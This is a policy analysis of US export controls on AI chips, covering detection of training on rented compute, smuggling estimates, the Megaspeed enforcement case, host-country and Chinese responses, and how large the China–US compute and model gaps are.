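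Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s and says it uses them to run a chatbot. The provider would expect busy days and quiet nights, and little traffic between the groups of chips that run separate copies of the model. Instead, all 1,000 chips work at full load for six weeks and exchange data in regular bursts every few seconds, which looks like training. At 40% of full speed, the chips could have done about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, a little under half of what DeepSeek's V3 needed.

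The provider can draw this conclusion without opening a file, but it could be wrong. A developer that has a model write millions of trial answers overnight produces the steady load of a training run but the light traffic of a chatbot. A customer that knows what the provider measures can also disguise the pattern, though this wastes computing power. The provider should treat an odd pattern as a reason to ask the customer about it, not as proof.

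How much a company can see also depends on its contract with the customer. A provider that runs the software on its servers can measure each chip's activity. A provider that hands over whole servers may see only their power use and network traffic. A landlord that supplies just a building and electricity often doesn't know who the end users are. Regulators therefore need to specify which company in the chain must keep the records.

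The more recent *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) seeks to reduce the need to trust the provider. It describes several separate layers of checks, including devices on the network cables, sensors outside the chips and protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all of them. Such equipment makes sense for a treaty between rival states. For the 12-million-TPP limit on rentals, bills and a well-checked customer identity already provide most of what is needed for enforcement. The most valuable addition would be requiring resellers to pass on the names of their own customers.

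### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts look for gaps between records. Nanos and colleagues compare the chips that leave factories with those that data centres outside China report having installed. They conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's other hardware, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 840,000 B200s, or about 650,000 if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and other overheads. The actual total also depends on how many of the chips are older models. For comparison, BIS had approved about 880,000 weaker chips for sale to China by May 2026.

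Some of the evidence of diversion is public. China's customs records show server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China in Taiwan's records. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but shipments involving Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is the price of an AI server.

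Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, which would account for between a quarter and a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe reexports from the United States are the largest source.

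The trade figures are strong evidence that AI servers are reaching China through other countries, but weaker evidence of how many are illegal, because a licensed H200 server could also appear in Chinese records as a Taiwanese product. The comparison with installed chips relies on finding every data centre outside China, and chips in any that the analysts miss will look smuggled. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the calculation.

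An earlier estimate was much lower. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) used press reports, market evidence and other clues to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates are compatible if smuggling continued at a similar or higher rate for two more years, but they are too imprecise to show a trend.

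Court cases give firmer numbers for a smaller part of the trade. In addition to the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner accused by prosecutors of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. Rogelberg cites suspicions that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, funnelled at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. These sums can't simply be added together, because prosecutors now say the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases overlap.

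### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rented out computing power for training AI models and was among Nvidia's biggest chip customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). In 2024, US officials began investigating whether it was helping Chinese customers get restricted chips. The company denies wrongdoing.

*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes what happened next, citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on an internal list of customers it would not sell to. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. *Fortune* reported that Nvidia's chief executive,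 Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, later told senators that Nvidia had acted because Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. According to press reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department was responsible for part of the delay: it paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and the listing stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted action.

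In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

BIS listed seven companies in all, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and Megaspeed companies in Malaysia and Thailand. All seven now need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule and didn't say that any diversion occurred. BIS can therefore list a company on much less evidence than a prosecutor needs, which makes the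 long wait harder to explain.

While the affiliates rule is suspended, the listing would not cover a new Megaspeed subsidiary in Japan until BIS found the subsidiary and added its name.

On 8 December prosecutors connected Megaspeed, which is not a defendant, to the Super Micro case when they added Sam Shao, a Chinese citizen who is now a fugitive, to the indictment. In *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Shao used his companies as a front for orders from Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The department told AFP that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the AFP report in The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

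The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Huang testified that diversion is difficult to control because it tends to happen at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That fairly describes the problem with KYC checks, and it is also an argument for location verification, which does not depend on knowing every buyer in the chain.

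### BIS's staff, budget and penalties

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million the year before. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about as much as the 2026 budget every five hours. The bureau has to use the money to write the rules, review licences and enforce controls on all civilian goods with military uses, not only chips.

BIS has had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. In 2025 one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. The bureau completes very roughly 1,500 checks on foreign buyers a year across all types of product.

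More inspectors would cost little compared with the value of the trade. If the five newly covered countries had 200 data centres with enough AI chips to warrant inspection, visiting each twice a year would take 400 visits. An officer who managed three visits a week could make about 130 a year after leave and travel, so BIS would need four officers. Even with supporting analysts and translators, they would cost a few million dollars a year. Criminal investigations take far more time because agents must trace payments and messages across several countries. The Super Micro charges came ten months after the shipments of spring 2025.

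Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught as well as the size of the penalty. If the allegation about the $510 million worth of servers is true, the maximum civil penalty would be just over $1 billion, on top of any prison sentences. But if a smuggler makes a profit of 30% on the value of the chips, a fine of twice their value makes smuggling unprofitable on average only if the authorities catch more than 15% of the trade and collect the fines.

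Collecting penalties is harder. A front company may have no assets by the time BIS finds it, and two of the three defendants in the December indictment are out of reach. BIS has more power over established companies. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of hard drives without licences. The penalty was well below the maximum but large enough for other manufacturers to notice.

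Large companies react to the risk. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries after the November rule, and add that Dell and Super Micro have reportedly held back servers that customers had already ordered. A few credible cases against sellers can therefore do more to prevent diversion than many cases against middlemen. However, sellers also turn away honest buyers, whom they cannot easily tell from dishonest ones.

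Money may not have been BIS's main constraint. The Megaspeed listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025, according to a Reuters report that Faisal cites. The gap of more than a year coincides with the trade truce with China. An agency cannot enforce its rules steadily if officials hold back cases to help negotiations or because a company objects. A deadline for deciding on each proposed listing, and a record of every contact with companies about an open investigation, would at least show Congress who was responsible for a delay.

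### Signs that a check is failing

Some warning signs appear in ordinary records long before a prosecution does:

- A country imports many more AI servers than its data centres have power to run.
- Companies founded in the past year or two, with no known customers, become some of a seller's largest buyers.
- Inspectors always announce their visits and never find anything wrong. With an honest trade of this size, they should still find lost paperwork and misplaced servers.
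- The share of chips that stop answering location checks rises, especially soon after delivery.
- Several tenants of one cloud provider stay just below the licensing threshold and share an address, a bank or a technical contact.
- A manufacturer refuses to sell to a company for months while BIS still allows others to do so.
- The extra price that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips falls although demand has not.
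- Orders jump in a neighbouring country soon after BIS tightens the rules in another. Konstantin Pilz, whom Rogelberg interviewed, expects smuggling networks to move from South-East Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

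## How host countries and China respond

BIS can refuse to license a chip, but it must rely on local governments to search a warehouse in Singapore or arrest a trader in Malaysia. The Chinese government can also turn away chips that BIS has approved.

### Malaysia's permits

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The permit falls under the Strategic Trade Act, the Malaysian law on goods with military uses. The trade ministry relied on a clause about goods that are not on the official control list, which requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry said the measure was meant to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

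The permit covers chips that leave the country, so it overlaps with only part of the American rules.

| Event | US licence needed? | Malaysian permit needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company ships 100 B200 servers to Shenzhen | Yes, with presumed denial | Yes |
| Servers bound for Shenzhen change ships at a Malaysian port | Yes, with presumed denial | Yes |
| A Malaysian company sells 100 B200 servers to another one | Yes | No |
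| A Malaysian company rents 500 B200s to a Beijing company | Yes, because 18 million TPP is above the limit | No |

Malaysian officials also need evidence before they can act. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. The trade figures that suggest diversion through Malaysia would not meet that standard because they include no company names.

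### Singapore's prosecutions

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to get round them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The cases involved servers worth about $390 million, which went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. A fraud charge requires a false statement, so it would not work against a trader whose supplier knew the real destination.

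Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, the cloud company on BIS's Entity List. Its police and customs began looking into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, and the government helped BIS inspect Megaspeed that June (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The police gave Megaspeed's former chief executive a stern warning for providing inaccurate information but found no basis for prosecution.

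Singapore and the United States each have information the other lacks. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore had asked the United States for information about Megaspeed and "not all of it was forthcoming". *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Singapore does not fully know where the chips ended up.

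One reason is that many of the chips never enter Singapore. The country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to Tham. Companies often place orders through a Singapore office and have the chips shipped directly to another country. Singapore's customs officers can check the invoices for these orders but can't open the boxes.

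### Taiwan, Japan and the Gulf

Taiwan can do more than most governments because so many of the chips and servers come from there. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of parties that Taiwanese companies need an export permit to supply. A company that supplies them without one breaks Taiwanese law as well as American law, so local prosecutors can bring the case.

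Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. These controls follow American equipment controls but did not affect Tencent's rental of 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. In the Gulf, the main obligations are in the agreements and licences that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated with Washington. BIS can enforce these terms by withholding the next shipment, but they bind only the companies that made the deal.

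### What the five countries stand to lose

The November 2026 rule required licences for most AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All five governments have promoted data-centre industries that depend on American chips, and their first reactions were mild.

**Malaysia** has the most to lose. Between January and September 2026 it approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment, 35.2% of all the investment it approved. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is roughly twice what all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. AsiaOne describes the 117 as approved projects, which is more plausible because most of that capacity can't yet be running.

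A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity and set aside half of it for Chinese customers. This is one unnamed person's guess, but it fits a Johor property consultant's comment that projects depending on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money.

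Johari told operators to comply. After BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, the ministry had operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. This seems to go further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology subject to US rules but does not cover leasing space. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that one of the seven, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian company's data centre in Johor. The ministry's instruction could have a quick effect there because the Malaysian company, unlike BIS, can cut off the power.

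**Singapore** is more concerned about getting chips for its own companies than about goods that are only billed there. Wong expected the loss of transshipment business to be manageable. The day after the US announcement, Singapore's digital minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access". Singapore has also offered to help American officials carry out checks on its territory. This is more useful to BIS than a promise to enforce US rules, because BIS would see the servers itself.

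**Indonesia** plans to coordinate its ministries, tighten supervision and ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Meutya Hafid, told operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computers for. Most cloud providers do not monitor their customers' work, so checking use would be a large change if Indonesia enforced it. Hafid also said exports remain possible with a licence. Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments matters more in the short term, since even a buyer with a licence cannot get servers if Nvidia will not ship them. Hafid's ministry said the companies had not officially told it about any halt.

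Forecasts from **Thailand** conflict. The head of its investment board expects little harm because the main digital investors are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and because rival countries face the same rule. Bangkokbiznews' *'BOI' มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports that he called the rule an extra reporting step. That is correct for American companies, but Thai, Japanese and Chinese companies need a licence.

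Two weeks later the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a think tank, saw a risk to projects worth 750 billion baht, very roughly $23 billion. In Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026), the institute sorts projects into three risk groups by how much they rely on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies. The board's forecast differs mainly because it covered Google and Microsoft rather than all companies.

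Nobody has a good figure for how much of South-East Asia's data-centre capacity is linked to China. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) estimates 32% to 63%. A lender could treat the rule as a problem for particular borrowers if the share is near 32%, but the rule would threaten the whole industry if it is near 63%.

**Brazil** has a smaller industry but is more ambitious about selling computing power abroad. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy and private data centres it encourages through a programme called Redata. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, uses ByteDance's data centre in the state of Ceará to show why Washington wants to know who uses chips in Brazil. If ByteDance owns the servers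 there, advanced chips for them have needed a licence since 2023 because the company is headquartered in Beijing. A Brazilian company now needs a licence for such chips too.

### The sovereignty objection

The United States can penalise a Malaysian company for renting a computer in Malaysia to a Chinese company, even if the rental breaks no Malaysian law. In May 2026, Noah Tan predicted that controls on cloud computing would make host countries lose revenue and relationships and would extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory.

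Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he said Malaysia would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysian factories, not chips imported for its data centres, so it's unclear from the speech how far Malaysia would resist the limit on rentals. Johari's instructions to operators suggest that it won't resist much.

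The United States replies that nobody has a right to American technology. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the same day that only trusted partners would keep their access to it, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). A seller may attach conditions to a sale, and a buyer who dislikes them can refuse. This is a good answer for chips that a Malaysian company has yet to order, but a weaker one for chips it bought before November 2026. Until then, BIS had said for 17 years that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules.

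Washington has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security may put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats matter in Malaysia because the United States is its largest foreign investor. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries.

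The heaviest penalties on host countries would also hurt American companies, including Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia. Washington is therefore more likely to punish particular companies than a whole country. It should also avoid punishing governments that allow inspections. If BIS found diversion during a visit and then punished the country, other governments would start refusing visits.

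### How Beijing limits purchases of American chips

China's government wants its companies to have powerful chips, but it also wants them to stop depending on American ones. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia model made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

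Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The rule guarantees Chinese chipmakers some customers while they improve their products, but some data centres will get slower chips, or wait longer for them, than if they could choose their supplier.

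The H200 met similar resistance. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers told shipping agents in January 2026 that the chip could not enter the country. But later that month the government reportedly approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. Noah Tan calls Beijing's response lukewarm. By late 2026, unnamed sources described a stockpile in Hong Kong that did not yet have permission to enter the mainland.

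A Chinese buyer can receive only the smaller of the amounts Washington and Beijing allow. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent. If Beijing let in 10,000, the number that several large internet companies had each reportedly received, BIS could halve or double its approval without changing how many Tencent got. The number of licences therefore doesn't show how much American policy affects what Chinese buyers receive.

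Renting abroad lets Chinese developers use Nvidia's best chips while data centres in China fill up with Huawei's. Beijing therefore has reason to object to the rental rule even though it limits chip imports itself. If the November rule removes much of the access to chips abroad, the H200 may become more attractive to Beijing.

### Rare earths

China also has a supply chain it can restrict. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Noah Tan, and the American defence industry needs them. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them.

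In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates, China announced much broader controls. They would have applied to certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to ship a $1,000 part containing $1 of Chinese rare earths to another country outside China. China copied the idea behind the American foreign direct product rule, but with a far lower minimum than the 25% of American content that BIS normally uses.

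The two governments suspended these measures before the rule on foreign-made products took effect. China's threat got BIS to give up the affiliates rule, at least temporarily. Noah Tan describes the truce as a tactical pause, since China can use the same controls again. Each use gives other countries more reason to build their own mines and magnet factories, but that takes years.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

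On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse.

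Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese officials will therefore learn who is exporting what before they decide how strict to be.

The draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let one company's software send questions to another company's model. This is probably because the user receives answers, while the weights and the methods behind them stay with the Chinese company. BIS reasoned similarly in 2009, when it concluded that renting out computing power was not an export. The exemption also has commercial value, since without it a Chinese company might need permission for every foreign customer of its chatbot.

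The exemption depends on where the model runs. Suppose Alibaba wants to offer a model on the restricted list to customers in Malaysia. If the model runs in Hangzhou and customers reach it through a website, the draft doesn't apply. If Alibaba installs the model on 500 rented B200s in Johor to give faster answers, it is deploying the model abroad and needs Chinese permission, even though customers use the same website. The data centre also needs an American licence, because 500 B200s exceed the rental limit, so either government could stop the project.

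### China's reply to the November 2026 rule

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rental rule. It accused the United States of departing from an agreement between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

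The threat went further than China's response in June, after BIS confirmed that the headquarters test applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. In Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), the commerce ministry complained that the United States was abusing export controls but did not mention countermeasures. The earlier guidance restated an existing requirement, while the November rule took away computing power that Chinese companies were renting legally.

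Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that President Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet within days, which gave China's threat extra force. Their meeting in Shenzhen did not stop the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Four days later, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its first additions in more than a year. So Washington did not go back to holding off on enforcement to preserve the truce.

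China could respond around 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the affiliates rule ends. China's matching suspension of its own controls ends at about the same time, and Beijing could let those controls return or offer to extend the suspension in exchange for easier terms on rentals.

### Whether buyers will turn to Chinese chips

Opponents of strict American terms argue that data-centre operators abroad will buy Chinese chips instead. Noah Tan takes this seriously because checking customers costs money, and operators could avoid some of that cost by buying from a supplier that requires fewer checks. South-East Asia's market for rented data-centre space should also grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If operators there chose Chinese chips, they might adopt Chinese technical standards as well.

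China has few AI chips to export for now. Noah Tan wrote in May 2026 that Chinese providers faced a severe shortage of them. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Production has probably grown since, but so has demand at home, partly because Beijing has told state-funded data centres to buy only Chinese chips.

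If Huawei exported 10% of that output as Ascend 910Cs, the 20,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 250 million, equal to roughly 6,900 B200s. That is less than half of what Tencent rented from one provider in Japan. These exports could supply a government's own AI project, but not an industry the size of Malaysia's.

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a deployment on that smaller scale, with 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips to be installed by 2026, but withdrew the remarks a day later. BIS had warned that same month that using Ascend chips could violate US rules because they had probably been made with American technology. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has good reason to avoid Ascend chips.

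The argument about Chinese chips is therefore weak for the next year or two, but stronger for data centres that will choose their equipment in 2030. BIS could weaken it further by deciding licences quickly for operators with clean records, because a long delay drives customers to other suppliers as much as a refusal does.

In the meantime, American operators are most likely to gain. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that the exemption for American companies will give their cloud businesses an advantage in Thailand. A Thai company that can't get chips in time may rent them from Amazon or Microsoft in Bangkok. Thailand would still have the computing power, but a foreign company would earn the profits and decide who may use it.

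## Measuring the effect on foreign AI developers

The United States restricts access to AI chips to slow AI development in China, while trying not to slow it elsewhere. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models but complain that they cannot get enough chips, so both critics and supporters of the controls can point to evidence.

### What a fair test needs

To judge whether the controls work, an analyst has to compare the compute and model quality of Chinese and American developers, then estimate what both would have been without the controls. The estimate is the hardest part because nobody can observe what would have happened.

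A Chinese company may be short of chips because BIS refused a licence, Chinese customs held the delivery, Nvidia had sold out or the company lacked the money. Company statements help to separate these causes. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because too few AI chips were available, so its shortage was not due to a lack of money. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese AI developers are short of capital as well as chips. If a start-up could never have paid for 100,000 H200s, export controls are not the reason it doesn't have them.

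### How much compute Chinese developers have

Chinese developers can use domestic chips, import licensed American ones, buy smuggled ones or rent chips abroad. In a December 2026 study, the Center for Technology and Statecraft counted six such routes and found that the five largest American developers have about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones. The United States as a whole has about eight times as much as China.

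Rhodium Group estimates the national ratio at about 6 to 1, but it compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies worldwide. This method could count a chip that ByteDance rents in Virginia on both sides and leave out a chip that OpenAI rents in Norway.

These ratios are rough, mainly because it is hard to estimate how much compute China rents. King's estimate ranges from 670,000 to 9 million H100s. Suppose American developers have the equivalent of 16 million H100s and Chinese developers 2 million, a ratio of 8 to 1. If analysts had missed another 1 million that Chinese companies rent from American providers, the true ratio would be 15 million to 3 million, or 5 to 1.

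Another forecast covers only the chips that China would obtain during 2026, excluding rentals. Its central estimate was the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, with a 90% chance that the true number would be between 150,000 and 600,000. A B300 does roughly as much 8-bit arithmetic as a B200, or about 2.3 H100s, so the estimate equals about 730,000 H100s, with a range of 340,000 to 1.4 million.

The forecaster expected about 60% of this compute to come from licensed H200s, 25% from Huawei's Ascend chips, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The H200 share would be about 436,000 chips. Nvidia's reported sales suggest only about 80,000 had been delivered by late October, which would cut the total to about 163,000 B300-equivalents, near the bottom of the range. But the forecaster allowed only about 48,000 B300-equivalents for smuggling and illegal manufacture together.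 If Nanos and colleagues are right that restricted Nvidia chips drawing 1.5 gigawatts have reached China over the years, that allowance could be much too low.

Converting different chips into one unit also hides differences that matter to developers. The H20, for example, has a low TPP but is good at generating text. An Ascend chip may have a fairly high TPP, but engineers have to rewrite software for it. A total in H100s or B300s is therefore a better guide to how large a model a country could train than to how many people it could serve.

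Electricity and buildings explain little of the gap in AI compute between China and the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Much of that capacity holds ordinary servers rather than AI chips, and published estimates of the Chinese figure differ by a factor of 15. Still, on these figures China has 43% of America's data-centre capacity but only an eighth of its AI compute, so it is probably short of chips rather than data centres.

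### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap compare closed American models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a reasonable estimate of China's, but this estimate leaves out Chinese companies that keep their best models closed.

Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach the scores of earlier closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

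| Measurement | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | Open-weight models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public questions | Nine benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
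| *How far behind are open models?*, private questions | Eight benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open-weight models do better on public questions partly because developers can prepare for them, and the questions may end up in the training data. A three-month lag on a well-known index is therefore probably a low estimate of the true gap. Nathan Lambert similarly argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with the same score.

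The size of the gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the date of the measurement. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, when it came out on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. Depending on which date they chose, people could use the gap to argue that the controls had failed or that they worked.

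In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy any chip it can afford and also designs its own. It may have had priorities other than open models, but its result shows that a developer needs more than chips to keep up.

A model several months behind the best American model can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. If BIS is worried about what a model can do, the number of months it lags is the wrong measure.

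### Why a large gap in compute can mean a small gap in models

The world's AI compute has been doubling about every seven months. If American and Chinese compute have both grown at that rate, an eightfold gap is three doublings, so China has about as much compute now as the United States had 21 months ago. China's best models, by comparison, are three to ten months behind the best American ones.

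Better algorithms account for part of the difference. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Developers in both countries benefit because the methods spread quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, this is because companies publish papers, hire one another's researchers and can learn a lot about a rival's model by using it.

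A Chinese developer therefore catches up in two ways at once, by getting more chips and by using better methods. If it keeps pace on both, its lag is:

**Lag in months = log₂(ratio of compute) ÷ (1/7 + 1/8)**

For a ratio of 8 to 1, the lag comes to about 11 months instead of 21.

The ratio also shrinks when the developer with fewer chips uses a larger share of them for a single training run. Suppose an American company has the equivalent of 1 million H100s and uses 100,000 of them for its largest training run and the rest to serve customers and run experiments. A Chinese company with 100,000 could use half of them for one run. The American company would then have ten times as many chips but use only twice as many in its largest run. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of less than four months, close to what Raschka and Epoch AI measured.

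This is a simple model, and the match may be partly luck. But it shows how the controls could have an effect even if Chinese models are strong. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can affect a whole ecosystem more easily than individual training runs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly finds that China, despite its overall disadvantage, has enough chips to match the scale of xAI's training run in Memphis, which used about 100,000.

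The controls limit the other work that the Chinese company can do during a large training run. With half its chips in one run, it has 50,000 left for experiments and customers, while the American company has 900,000. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Any measure of the controls' effect should therefore include experiments, customers and service limits as well as benchmark scores.

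Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research.

### Learning from another model's answers

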